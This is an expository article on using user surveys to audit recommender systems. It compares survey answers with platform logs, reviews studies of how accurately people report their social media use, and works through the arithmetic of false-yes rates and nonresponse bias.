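# User surveys as a way to audit recommender systems, and how their answers differ from logged behaviour

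## What a survey audit is and what platform logs record

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on an online service, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video or a suggested song. Auditing a recommender means gathering evidence on what it shows to whom and whether the results do harm. Researchers, regulators and the companies themselves can ask users what a platform has shown them, why they think it did so, and whether they wanted it. A survey audit is a study that draws conclusions about the recommender from the answers. The other main source of evidence is the log, a record that a platform, device or browser makes automatically of what it displayed and what the user then did. Answers and logs often disagree, sometimes because one of them is wrong and sometimes because they measure different events.

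### How a recommender picks an item

*Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes five steps that most large recommenders share. The system takes the inventory of available items, removes those that break the platform's rules, picks candidates the user may like, ranks them by predicted interest, and then partly reorders the list, for example to keep similar items apart. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) quotes YouTube's developers, who say that the candidate step selects a few hundred videos from a huge corpus and the ranking step scores each one.

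The recommender bases its predictions on past behaviour, so the log is an input to it as well as a record of its output. Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories have engaged with, content-based filtering recommends items similar to those the user has engaged with, and most platforms mix the two. "Engagement" covers the logged actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Platforms want to show relevant or useful things but, as Howard and colleagues point out, they usually approximate relevance by engagement.

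A platform also runs more than one recommender. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that make recommendations, including the homepage, autoplay and the short-video section, and each has its own development team and objectives. A respondent asked what "YouTube recommended" could be thinking of any of them.

### What a log contains

Companies rarely publish their logs, but a few have released anonymised extracts for research. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. It covers 10 million users, almost 20 million videos and about 40.8 billion displays over six months. Each row pairs one user with one video and contains their ID numbers, the place where the video appeared (feed or search, for instance), the operating system and app, the seconds watched, and six yes-or-no fields. According to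 the published totals, each of these six fields is rarely a yes.

| Action | Total | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1.17 billion | 2.9% |
| Opening the comments | 481 million | 1.2% |
| Share | 263 million | 0.64% |
| Click on the author's profile | 85 million | 0.21% |
| Bookmark | 40 million | 0.10% |
| Dislike | 12 million | 0.03% |

The six reactions appear in at most about 5% of rows. For the other 95% or so of videos shown, the log's only evidence of what the viewer thought is watch time, which averaged about 21 seconds.

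An impression is one logged display of one item to one user, but this dataset combines all of a user's impressions of a video into one row, which records the details of the first impression and the total watch time across all of them. Most users generate few views, and a small group generates most of the engagement. An average over rows therefore mostly describes that small group, whereas an unweighted survey counts each respondent once.

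A second extract comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 300 million daily users. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of unwanted recommendations, uses it because it records when users press the "Do not recommend" and "Report" buttons. About 29% of users pressed one of these buttons on at least one video, but the others may have seen videos they disliked without pressing either. The extract lacks Kuaishou's ranking scores and the order in which the app recommended the videos, so it shows what people watched but not how strongly the system promoted each video.

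Howard and colleagues describe company logs that also keep intermediate scores, such as the predicted probability that a user will engage with an item, so that engineers can trace a harmful recommendation back to its cause. Outsiders don't have these logs. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) write in *Auditing Algorithms* that outsiders face algorithms that change often and silently, with no remaining record of what users have seen.

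What a log records also depends on which buttons the designers provide. Until 2016, the only reaction button on a Facebook post was the like. Then, as Meßmer and Degeling recount, Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, and weighted them five times as heavily as a like in its ranking. Facebook could now log anger as a reaction, and for a while an angry reaction helped a post rank higher. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it.

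### Where the survey audit came from

The term "audit" in this sense comes from field experiments on discrimination, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. They randomly assign which employer gets which name, so a difference in replies suggests that the name caused it.

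In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed extending this tradition to internet platforms and sketched five designs. Researchers could read the code, send a platform automated queries (scraping), run fake accounts (sock puppets), or pay real people to act as testers (crowdsourcing). In the remaining design, the "noninvasive user audit", ordinary users answer questions about what they did online or, more thoroughly, hand over all their search queries and results. Sandvig and colleagues conceded that it "may be stretching a point" to call this an audit.

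A survey audit leaves the platform undisturbed and is unlikely to break anyone's terms of service. That mattered a good deal in 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues were writing and one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal in the United States. But they raised three objections to the method, which have been repeated ever since.

The first objection concerns cause. If poorer users report worse search results, the algorithm may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Without random assignment, the answers cannot separate these two explanations. The objection is fair, but it is not specific to surveys. Sandvig and colleagues make it against scraping, and it applies equally to logs unless the platform has randomised something.

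A survey can detect unequal treatment of a group only if enough members of that group answer. A study of racial and economic injustice therefore needs a diverse, representative and properly weighted sample, which is expensive.

They considered the third objection, unreliable self-report, the most serious and possibly "insurmountable". People forget, and they shade their answers towards what seems respectable. They noted that in other survey research this pressure has produced error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared answers with measured behaviour. Their example was "Did you vote in the last election?", a question with an obvious respectable answer. People feel no similar duty to have seen a particular video, so the figure shows that self-reports can be badly wrong but doesn't estimate the error in questions about feeds, which later studies have measured directly. They also expected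 people to be guarded about health, money, race and income, the areas where discrimination matters most.

In their 2014 paper, Sandvig and colleagues thought screenshots, saved pages and browser plug-ins would help user surveys by replacing memory with a record, but they preferred paid testers for most purposes. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) cites one such study, in which Robertson and colleagues combined a survey with a browser extension to look for partisan bias in Google's search results.

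### Whether a survey counts as an audit

Academic auditors have mostly not used surveys. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits and excluded nine "user studies" because they examined human behaviour rather than the machine's. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, classified 176 audits of online platforms. Of these, 87 used scraping without imitating a particular user, 48 used scraping that imitated one, and 32 used crowdsourcing. The rest repurposed advertising tools, came from the platforms themselves or, in one case, read source code. The classification has no category for surveys. One reason, according to *Why am I seeing this* (2024), is that auditors traditionally excluded real users to keep control of the test.

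Bandy's line makes sense for his example, an interview study of how people understood a neighbourhood walkability score. It works less well for a survey that asks several thousand people whether their feed showed them a certain kind of post. Their answers are evidence about the system's output, though possibly poor evidence. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, gives the common definition of an audit as a systematic assessment of an algorithm's negative impacts on the rights and interests of the people affected. It would be odd for that definition to exclude surveys of those people.

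Regulators have been more welcoming. In 2021, with Britain preparing an online safety law, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) set out six methods that a regulator might use:

- **Code audit:** reading the source code, or a plain-English description of it, to learn what the designers intended.
- **User survey:** asking users about their experience through questionnaires or interviews.
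- **Scraping audit:** collecting pages automatically to describe what a platform displays.
- **API audit:** requesting data through an interface that the platform provides for other people's programs.
- **Sock-puppet audit:** running automated accounts to see what a given profile would receive.
- **Crowd-sourced audit:** having real users collect what they see, by hand or with a browser extension.

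This list splits Sandvig's noninvasive audit in two, with the questions assigned to the user survey and the browser records to crowdsourcing. The survey's limited role is to give a "rough picture" of problems for inspectors to investigate by other means. The institute's example is a 2020 Ofcom poll in which respondents named social media as one of the largest sources of Covid-19 misinformation. That result is a good reason to open an inquiry, but it does not establish whether a ranking algorithm showed people the misinformation or someone they knew sent it to them.

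Surveys may be useful for more than scouting. Meßmer and Degeling consider a case in which TikTok's main feed shows too many self-harm videos to a young adult in a personal crisis. Scraping could estimate how many such videos circulate, and sock puppets could show how fast the feed adapts to someone who lingers on them. Neither method would reveal much about how the videos affect a person, so Meßmer and Degeling suggest surveying about 1,000 regular users to study those effects. They judge that a survey combined with a data or scraping audit could be enough, but they still hold that users' beliefs about how the algorithm works give no causal information about it.

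Auditors have also recently used survey data to create simulated users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) says that audits with real users are hard to scale, so it takes personas from survey data and has a language model operate the accounts instead. The evidence about the recommender comes from what it recommends to these accounts.

### Three kinds of survey

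Surveys of a recommender differ in who can run them and in how much time passes between the item and the question.

An independent population survey needs no permission from any platform. A regulator, university or polling firm recruits people from the general public and asks what they have come across, usually over some past period. The survey can ask the same questions about several platforms and reach people who have quit one. The investigators do not know what a respondent's screen displayed unless the respondent agrees to share a record.

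A platform's recall survey also asks about a past period, such as the last seven days, but the company draws the sample from its own accounts, so it can compare each person's answers with their account's log. The company also chooses the questions and decides whether to share the results outside the company. A contractor can do the work if the company grants access.

In-feed surveys appear inside the product and ask about an item the user has just seen. The company knows which item the answer refers to, and the user has had little time to forget it. Only someone who controls the product can run one. Outsiders can approximate it with a browser extension that records what volunteers see, or with experience sampling, in which people answer a short questionnaire, perhaps a single question, at regular or random moments. Howard and colleagues rate experience sampling as probably cheaper and less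 of a burden than diaries or "stimulated recall", where an interviewer takes a person through their own viewing history item by item. In-feed questions suit judgements of single items but are poor at catching a harm that builds up over weeks, since no single video may seem worth complaining about.

### From selection to report

The path from a recommendation to a survey answer has seven steps. The system selects an item, the app displays it, and the person notices it, acts on it, judges it, remembers it, and reports it in the survey. People often judge an item before they act on it, or never act, but the sequence makes it easier to say what a given number measures. Exposure, the second step, means that an item was in view, whether or not the person paid attention to it or remembers it.

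Suppose a nineteen-year-old opens a short-video app on a Monday night and the feed offers her a clip promoting a crash diet.

**Selection.** The platform showed her the clip because people with similar histories had watched it to the end, and the ranking model predicted that she would too. An internal log may keep the score for that prediction, but she can only guess why she was shown the clip.

**Display.** The clip fills her screen and the log gains a row: her ID, the clip's ID, "feed". She has now been exposed.

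When a platform logs that a video played for 21 seconds, the user may have been watching it or talking to her sister. Watch time is some evidence of attention, but asking her on the spot would give better evidence.

Suppose a user opens the comments on an item to see whether anyone has objected to it, then swipes on. The log records that she opened the comments. When Poslavsky and colleagues modelled how similar VK's users are, they counted opening the comments as a positive interaction unless the user had also pressed dislike, so their rule would count hers as positive.

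**Judgement.** The clip upset her and she would rather not see another, but she pressed no button, so no log records this. If asked, she would say she wants fewer such clips, which is her stated preference. An analyst would infer from her choices or logged actions that she wants more, and this inference is called her revealed preference.

**Memory.** By the following Sunday she may have forgotten the clip, or may place it on another app or in an earlier week.

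**Report.** She then receives a questionnaire asking whether she has seen "content promoting unhealthy eating" in the last seven days. She has to decide whether a crash diet fits the phrase and whether she is willing to tell a stranger. If she says yes, she may tick the same box whether she saw one such clip or a week of them.

A "no" from her would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the app never displayed such a clip, or that she missed it, forgot it, did not think of it as unhealthy, or chose not to report it. A "yes" could refer to something a friend sent her, which the recommender never chose. The log would distinguish a friend's message from a recommendation because it has a field for where the item appeared.

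But the log is also incomplete at the first step, because it identifies the clip only by a number, and somebody must still decide whether that number stands for diet content. The VK release contains no video, sound or text. A company has the clips, but its automatic filters have already missed any rule-breaking clip that is still circulating. Howard and colleagues therefore list user surveys as one way to find what moderation missed, along with better classifiers, user reports and the work of outside organisations. They also list several meanings of the prevalence of harmful content, including content that users could find by searching, content the platform shows them unprompted, and content they remember seeing. These are counted at different steps of the sequence, so there is no reason to expect the counts to match.

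| Audit question | Source that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often did the platform display this item, and to which accounts? | Platform log |
| Did it arrive through the feed or through a search? | Platform log, if it has a field for place |
| Why did the system rank it so high? | Internal log with ranking scores |
| Did the user want this item? | In-feed survey |
| How many users remember a bad experience in the past week? | Recall survey |
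| How do experiences compare across platforms, including among people who have left? | Independent population survey |
| Do people keep watching what they say they dislike? | Answers and logs for the same people |
| Did a change to the recommender cause a change in what users see or feel? | Randomised experiment, with logs or answers as the outcome |

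## How accurately people report what they use and see

A recall survey helps an auditor only if people's answers reflect what happened on their screens. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people how long or how often they use a platform and comparing the answers with a log. The two agree only modestly. An auditor usually needs people to report what their feed contained, which is harder, and there is much less evidence on how accurately they do that.

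### Four steps from question to answer

In *Background Papers*, a 1984 collection on psychology and survey design, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues give a widely used account of how people answer survey questions. A respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, make any judgement it calls for, and choose a response. Their example is a question about visits to the doctor in the past two weeks, but respondents make the same errors at these steps when asked about a feed.

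Some respondents take "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, while others count back fourteen days. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?*, cite a study in which 53% of respondents took "weekday" to mean Monday to Friday and 33% took it to mean all seven days. They add that one person may count time spent reading Facebook's notifications, while another counts only time spent scrolling or typing. Words like "harmful" and "recommended" can be interpreted in even more ways.

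People usually answer a question even when they don't understand it. Martin (2006) explains in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, a US Census Bureau guide, that asking a question implies the respondent should be able to answer it, so many people work out a plausible meaning and answer that. Small words can also suggest an answer. Elizabeth Loftus found in an experiment that people who had watched films of accidents were more likely to say yes to "Did you see the broken headlight?" than to "Did you see a broken headlight?", whether or not the film showed one. Similarly, a survey that asks users whether they saw "the" videos from a well-publicised scandal could lead some to say yes when they hadn't seen them.

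Memory causes a different kind of error. People can remember two similar visits to the doctor as one, and Tourangeau and colleagues describe this inability to tell repeated events apart as a major source of forgetting. A feed consists almost entirely of similar, repeated events. In *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) found that TikTok delivered an average of 6,070 videos to each of their 103 participants in one month, or about 200 a day.

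Someone who remembers a video must still judge whether it appeared in the last seven days. People tend to place emotionally striking events too close to the present, so a shocking video from three weeks ago can end up in last week's count. Survey researchers call this telescoping. When there are too many events to count, people estimate. Ernala and colleagues suspect that some respondents work out their daily average using only the days they opened the app, which makes the average too high.

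Finally, respondents have to fit their answers to the survey's format. They round to convenient numbers, and they treat the options as a hint about what is normal, so a list that stops at "more than 1 hour" gives them a different idea of heavy use from one that stops at "more than 3 hours". A list can also miss problems that it doesn't include. Martin describes an American survey on the country's most important problem, conducted just as a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five people named food and energy shortages when answering in their own words, but only one respondent volunteered that answer when given a list without it. A checklist of online harms could miss a new harm for the same reason.

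People also leave out things that embarrass them, and sometimes invent things to avoid disappointing an interviewer. Sandvig and colleagues feared that this would ruin user surveys, but wanting to look good doesn't easily explain how people report their time on social media. Boyle, Baez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* that young people probably expect adult researchers to approve of less social media use, yet they tend to overstate theirs.

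Martin notes that little research shows respondents go through these steps in sequence. Tourangeau and colleagues themselves accept that a person may pick an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. The steps are still a useful checklist because errors at different steps need different remedies; for example, clearer wording won't help someone remember a video they have forgotten.

### Average error and correlation

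Suppose three people use an app for one, two and three hours a day. If they report two, four and six hours, the average is twice the true one, but the correlation between report and log is 1 because the answers are in the right order and proportion. If they report three, two and one, the average is right but the order is reversed.

Real data can come surprisingly close to the doubled case. Ernala and colleagues summarise a small study by Reynol Junco in which 45 students said they spent 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their laptops recorded 26. The correlation between report and log was nevertheless 0.59, higher than in most later studies. (The software missed the students' phones, so some of the gap was probably real use.)

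Average error matters most to an auditor who wants to estimate an average, such as how much time teenagers spend on an app. An auditor who wants to know whether heavy users fare worse than light users can tolerate a lot of average error, but needs reported use to correlate reasonably well with logged use, and needs the errors to be unrelated to how people fare. If unhappy users overstate their use by an hour and happy users report theirs correctly, unhappy users will appear to use the app more in a survey even when logged use is the same for both groups.

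### Reports of time and frequency

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021), which statistically pooled 66 comparisons from 44 earlier studies, with about 52,000 participants in total. It found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). Squared, that correlation means that differences in logged use account for only about 14% of the variation in what people report. Most comparisons (49) concerned phones, and 13 concerned social media.

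For 49 comparisons, Parry and colleagues also measured how far the average report was from the average log. The average report was within 5% of the average log in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Overall, reports were 21% above logs, but the confidence interval ran from 6% below to 54% above, so the pooled data do not establish that people generally overstate their use. Individual errors can cancel out in a group average, so individual answers were probably less accurate than these averages. Results also varied widely between studies, and none of the features the researchers tested, such as the logging method or the population, explained the variation.

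Question wording explains some of the gap between reported and logged use. Ernala and colleagues, a team of two Facebook researchers and two university researchers, matched survey answers from 49,934 Facebook users in 15 countries with the company's server logs. They tested ten questions, some taken or adapted from earlier research and some newly written, and each respondent answered one. The server stopped counting time when a person switched to another app or did nothing for 30 seconds. The results for five of the ten questions show how much accuracy depends on the answer format.

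| Question | Answer format | Too high | Too low | Correlation with log | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day typically spent | Typed number | 89% | 11% | 0.29 | 189 minutes |
| Minutes a day in the past week | Typed number | 52% | 48% | 0.25 | 88 minutes |
| Time a day in the past week | Typed hours and minutes | 86% | 14% | 0.24 | 256 minutes |
| Time a day in the past week | Six options | 39% | 34% | 0.40 | 1.2 options |
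| Visits a day | Five options | 18% | 49% | 0.42 | 1.0 option |

People who typed a number of hours reported using Facebook for an average of four hours a day, but the logs showed an average of 1.3. Asking for minutes instead cut the average error by more than half. Ernala and colleagues suggest that the word "hours" leads people to assume they must spend at least one. Some typed answers were impossible, such as the 24 hours a day reported by 77 people. The researchers capped the highest 5% of answers before computing the averages above, as analysts usually do, and accuracy was worse without the cap.

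Ernala and colleagues recommend using a multiple-choice question to measure time spent. It asks people roughly how long they spent "actively using Facebook" on an average day in the past week, with six options from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours. Of all the questions about time, it had the highest correlation with logged time, and its error had no significant relationship with how much people actually used the site. Even so, only 27% of respondents picked the correct option, compared with the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. One in five said they spent more than three hours a day, but according to the logs, only 6% did.

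The question about visits had a slightly higher correlation, but people understated how often they opened Facebook, whereas they overstated their time on it. No single adjustment for "social media use" could therefore correct both answers.

Respondents couldn't tell how accurate their answers were. On average they rated their answers between "somewhat" and "very" accurate, but these ratings were almost unrelated to the actual error (a correlation of −0.07). An auditor would therefore gain almost no accuracy by keeping only the confident respondents.

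The size of the error also differed between groups. When people typed in their hours, the average error was four hours larger in Thailand than in Germany, and teenagers and young adults were less accurate than older people on most questions. The multiple-choice format largely removed the differences by age and gender, but not those between countries. *Measurement*, a paper on ageing and self-reports, points out that a reported difference between two age groups can be real, a product of how the groups answer, or a mixture of the two. Boyle and colleagues found that students who reported using more platforms were more likely to make a substantial error, which is a problem for audits that compare platforms.

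Errors on TikTok may be larger still. Goetzen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Likes and Fragments*, studied 255 users who donated their TikTok data files and estimated their weekly use by choosing one of five bands, from under four hours to more than 48. About 78% chose a band that was too high, 4% chose too low, and 18% were right, compared with the 20% expected from picking a band at random. All 72 people who claimed more than 24 hours a week overstated their use.

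Goetzen and colleagues also found no significant relationship between logged time and reported time in a regression that included the number of videos watched and the number of sessions. Both tend to rise with time spent, which left little for logged time to explain, so the result doesn't show that the simple correlation was zero. People who liked more videos gave higher estimates, which fits earlier psychological work suggesting that emotional involvement in an activity affects how long it seems to last.

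A more recent study found almost no average error. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, used an app that recorded three weeks of activity on the Android phones of 495 American adolescents, most of them about 14. The app logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media a day, and the adolescents afterwards reported 1.63 for the same period. The correlation between logged and reported use was 0.64, but it fell to 0.50 when the question was about a typical day in the past year. On that question, 22% of the adolescents overestimated their use by at least half an hour and 31% underestimated it by at least half an hour. The average report was still only 12 minutes below the log, because errors in the two directions largely cancelled.

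The adolescents' answers about gaming appear far less accurate. They reported 2.48 hours a day, while the logs showed 0.52, and the correlation between the two was 0.08. But the adolescents said that only a third of their gaming took place on phones, so the question covered gaming that the phone logs didn't record. *How we browse* (2021) also found that most people overstated their browsing time, but its browser extension recorded computers and not phones. To account for this, it included a second analysis that scaled each person's answer down to 56% of its value. Some of the disagreement between answers and logs in this literature surely arises because respondents give fair answers about activity that the logs don't cover.

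Griffiths and colleagues asked their 103 TikTok users to rate how often they had used the app in the past month, from "never" to "constantly", rather than estimate hours. Of these users, 42 had a diagnosed eating disorder. The ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of videos in each person's TikTok file and 0.65 with the number of sessions. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that such scales do better because people need only a general impression and don't have to do arithmetic. That is plausible, but the much larger Facebook study gives reason to doubt it, because similar questions ("How much do you usually use Facebook?") reached correlations of only about 0.25.

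Even when reported and logged use correlate reasonably well, people who give the same answer can have very different exposure. Of the people who said they "sometimes" used TikTok, one had received 99 videos in the month and another 19,526, or about three a day compared with 650. If a harm depends on the amount of exposure, an analyst who groups these two people together is likely to miss it. The study found no sign that people with eating disorders reported less accurately than others, but it was too small to detect anything except a large difference.

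A simple way to avoid most of these errors when measuring time spent is to have people open a time-tracking tool, such as the screen-time page on a phone, and copy the figure, as Ernala and colleagues advise. But those pages count minutes, and there is no equivalent for an auditor who wants to know how many self-harm videos a feed displayed last week.

### When the error depends on mood

Reporting error that is unrelated to the outcome makes associations look weaker, but it doesn't create an association where none exists. If reported use has a correlation of 0.38 with true use, and true use has a correlation of 0.20 with low mood, the survey will show a correlation of about 0.38 × 0.20, or 0.08, between reported use and low mood. Detecting that correlation takes roughly seven times as many respondents as a perfect measure of use would need.

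If errors in reported use depend on mood, a survey can show an association between use and well-being that doesn't exist. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's reporting errors was related to their well-being, and several others in which it was related to how much they used the medium. They think the errors are probably systematic, though their meta-analysis could not settle it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that adolescents' reports of their social media use over the past year were associated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and withdrawal, but their phone-logged use was not. The association was tiny (0.05 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and one result passing a significance test while another fails doesn't prove that the two differ. Also, parents reported the symptoms, so an adolescent's mood can't have directly affected both answers.

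The most detailed test is more favourable to self-reports, at least as Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022) interpret it. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, they prompted 159 adolescents six times a day for three weeks to report how long they had used Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour, and how they felt. Software on the adolescents' phones logged their use of the same three apps.

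Adolescents who had to recall only an hour of use still reported 14 minutes on average, when the logged average was six. Forgetting can hardly explain that gap, so shortening the recall period won't remove all the error. Reported and logged use correlated at 0.44 when comparing different adolescents, and at 0.30 when comparing the same adolescent's heavier and lighter hours.

Verbeij and colleagues then asked whether reports and logs at least predicted the same outcomes, and concluded that their predictive power was comparable. The results for closeness to friends support this conclusion. Adolescents felt closer to their friends than usual after using the apps more than usual, and the effect was almost identical in both sources (0.094 from reports and 0.096 from logs). For well-being, the two sources support different conclusions.

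| Comparison | Effect on well-being, from self-reports | Effect on well-being, from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier users against lighter users | −0.24 (significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Each person's heavier hours against their lighter hours | 0.004 (not significant) | 0.058 (significant) |

A researcher with only the survey would report that heavy users are less happy, while one with only the logs would report that adolescents feel slightly better than usual after using social media more. Verbeij and colleagues treat −0.24 and −0.07 as comparable because the p-value for the difference was 0.04, above their threshold of 0.017, which was corrected for multiple tests. But a non-significant result among 159 people doesn't show that there is no difference. The difference in the lower row was statistically significant, and its size (0.79) was just below the 0.80 at which their guideline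 classes two measures as "hardly comparable". When they estimated a separate effect for each adolescent, reports and logs agreed in 51% of cases on whether social media raised, lowered or barely changed well-being.

In this study, self-reports predicted one outcome as well as logs did, but gave quite different results for another. One explanation is that people who feel low describe their day more gloomily and also give higher estimates of their time online. Another is that self-reports capture what a phone log misses, such as use on a laptop or time spent thinking about a conversation after closing the app. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. An auditor who finds that unhappy users report more of something should check the result against a log before blaming the recommender.

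### Reports of what people saw

All of these comparisons cover how much people used a platform, not what the posts or videos were about. Checking people's reports of content takes much more work, because someone has to record each person's feed and then label every item in it. Griffiths and colleagues only counted the videos in the TikTok files they collected, but the files held a link to every video delivered, so researchers could in principle have labelled the videos and asked people which kinds they remembered.

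Ernala and colleagues cite older studies that found people's reports of their television, newspaper and news use unreliable, including Markus Prior's *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), which found that people overstate their news exposure. They also describe a study by Katherine Haenschen that compared 828 American adults' reports of their political activity on Facebook with digital records. People understated how often they posted status updates and overstated how often they shared links to news. The errors went in opposite directions even though the two questions were similar and both concerned people's own actions, which should be easier to remember than posts they scrolled past.

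None of this shows how often people would wrongly say they had seen a particular kind of post. Boyle and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because one of their questions had a yes-or-no answer. They tracked 320 incoming college students across phones, tablets and computers for two weeks, then asked which platforms the students had actively used in that time. Of these students, 289 said they had used Facebook, but only 206 had any logged use of it.

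Of the 114 students with no logged Facebook use, at least 83 must therefore have said they used it, a false-yes rate of at least 73%. The same calculation for Twitter gives at least 29%. Some of these students may have used Facebook on a device without the logging software, so part of the mismatch may come from incomplete logs. Others may have thought the question was whether they were Facebook users in general. Reported and logged numbers of users were almost equal for Instagram and Snapchat, which nearly everyone used.

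The Facebook figure does not apply to a question about self-harm videos, because having an account gives people a reason to say yes that they would not have for a type of video. But the example shows that yes-or-no questions are most vulnerable to false yeses when an experience is rare, because nearly everyone surveyed has not had it and could wrongly say yes.

### False yeses and rare content

Two numbers describe the errors in a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of people who saw the content and say so. Specificity is the share of people who did not see it and correctly say no. Together with the true rate, they determine what the survey will find:

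reported rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity))

If 2% of users saw a certain kind of content last week, and a survey question about it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, then 20 of 1,000 respondents saw the content and 16 of them say yes. Of the 980 who didn't see it, 5%, or 49 people, also say yes. That makes 65 yeses, a rate of 6.5%, which is more than three times the true rate. Only about a quarter of the people who said yes had seen the content, so anything the auditor then learns about "exposed users" mostly describes people who were not exposed.

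The same question would understate how many people saw common content. If half of all users had seen something, 42.5% would report it. With these error rates, the survey overstates exposure to content that fewer than 20% of people saw and understates it for content that more people saw. Comparing harms by reported rate would therefore make rare harms look closer in frequency to common ones than they are.

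An auditor who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 ÷ 0.75, which is 2%. The correction is exact here because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice the auditor has to estimate them, and a small error in the specificity is enough to make the result useless. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 93% instead of 95%, the calculation becomes −0.005 ÷ 0.73, which gives an impossible rate of −0.7%.

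| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate when 6.5% say yes and sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.7% (impossible) |
| 94% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.3% |
| 97% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 8.1% |

Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, with specificity still at 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.7%. For rare content, people who say yes by mistake are a bigger concern than people who forget what they saw or won't admit it, though questionnaire designers often worry about the second group.

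As long as people who saw the content are more likely to say yes than people who didn't, the false-yes rate can't exceed the reported rate. If 6.5% of respondents say yes, at most 6.5% of those who didn't see the content do, so specificity is at least 93.5%, apart from sampling error. This rules out the 93% assumption that produced the impossible result, but the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

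Sampling error widens the range even when the auditor knows both error rates exactly. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily move the reported rate between about 5% and 8%. The formula converts those figures to true rates of zero and 4%, so the auditor could not tell from a survey of that size whether the content had reached anyone.

Comparisons between platforms are somewhat safer, because a false-yes rate that is the same on both cancels out when one reported rate is subtracted from the other. It still makes the relative difference look smaller. If one platform showed the content to 2% of its users and another to 4%, the reported rates would be 6.5% and 8%, so the second rate would look less than a quarter higher when it was actually double. Comparisons also depend on the false-yes rate staying the same. If news coverage of a scandal raised it from 5% to 6.5%, the first platform's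 reported rate would also rise to about 8%, although its feed had not changed.

The best way to estimate these error rates is to record some respondents' feeds, label what appeared, and compare the labels with those respondents' answers. A cheaper but rougher check is to ask about an invented item, such as a viral challenge that never existed. The share of respondents who say they saw it is the false-yes rate for that item. That rate applies to the real items only if the invented one is about as easy as they are to mistake for something familiar.

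## Who answers, and how the answers are weighted

Even if every answer is accurate, a survey gives the wrong rate when the people who answer have had different experiences from the people who don't. Auditors can partly correct for this by counting some answers more heavily than others. The correction works for differences they can measure, such as age or time spent on the app, but fails when the experience itself affects who answers.

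### How people go missing from a survey

Coverage error arises when some of the people an auditor wants to learn about had no chance of being invited. Nonresponse bias arises when people who ignore the invitation differ from those who accept it in whatever the survey measures. Some people who accept also drop out partway through.

In *balance*, a paper on Meta's software for weighting surveys, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) use the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election as their example. The magazine polled 10 million people from its readership, phone lists and club memberships. About 2.4 million replied, and the magazine predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. The magazine's lists left out many poorer voters, which is coverage error. According to later research, though, the wrong prediction was mostly due to nonresponse,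 because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were keener to reply.

Dropout can also remove the information an auditor needs to correct the other errors. From 2020 to 2022, Facebook invited some of its users to take a Covid-19 survey run by two universities. The survey put its questions about age, education and race at the end. Andridge (2023) reanalysed the American answers in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* and could not use about 15% of the records because those final questions were incomplete.

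### Why a large sample doesn't help

The American part of that survey collected about 250,000 answers a week, yet it badly overstated how many adults had received a Covid vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared it with official vaccination counts and found that by May 2021 it was 17 percentage points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 answers per round was off by about four. They explain the difference with a formula:

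error = r × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here n is the number of answers, N is the size of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, which is 0.5 if half would say yes. The term r is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. In a random sample, r is almost exactly zero.

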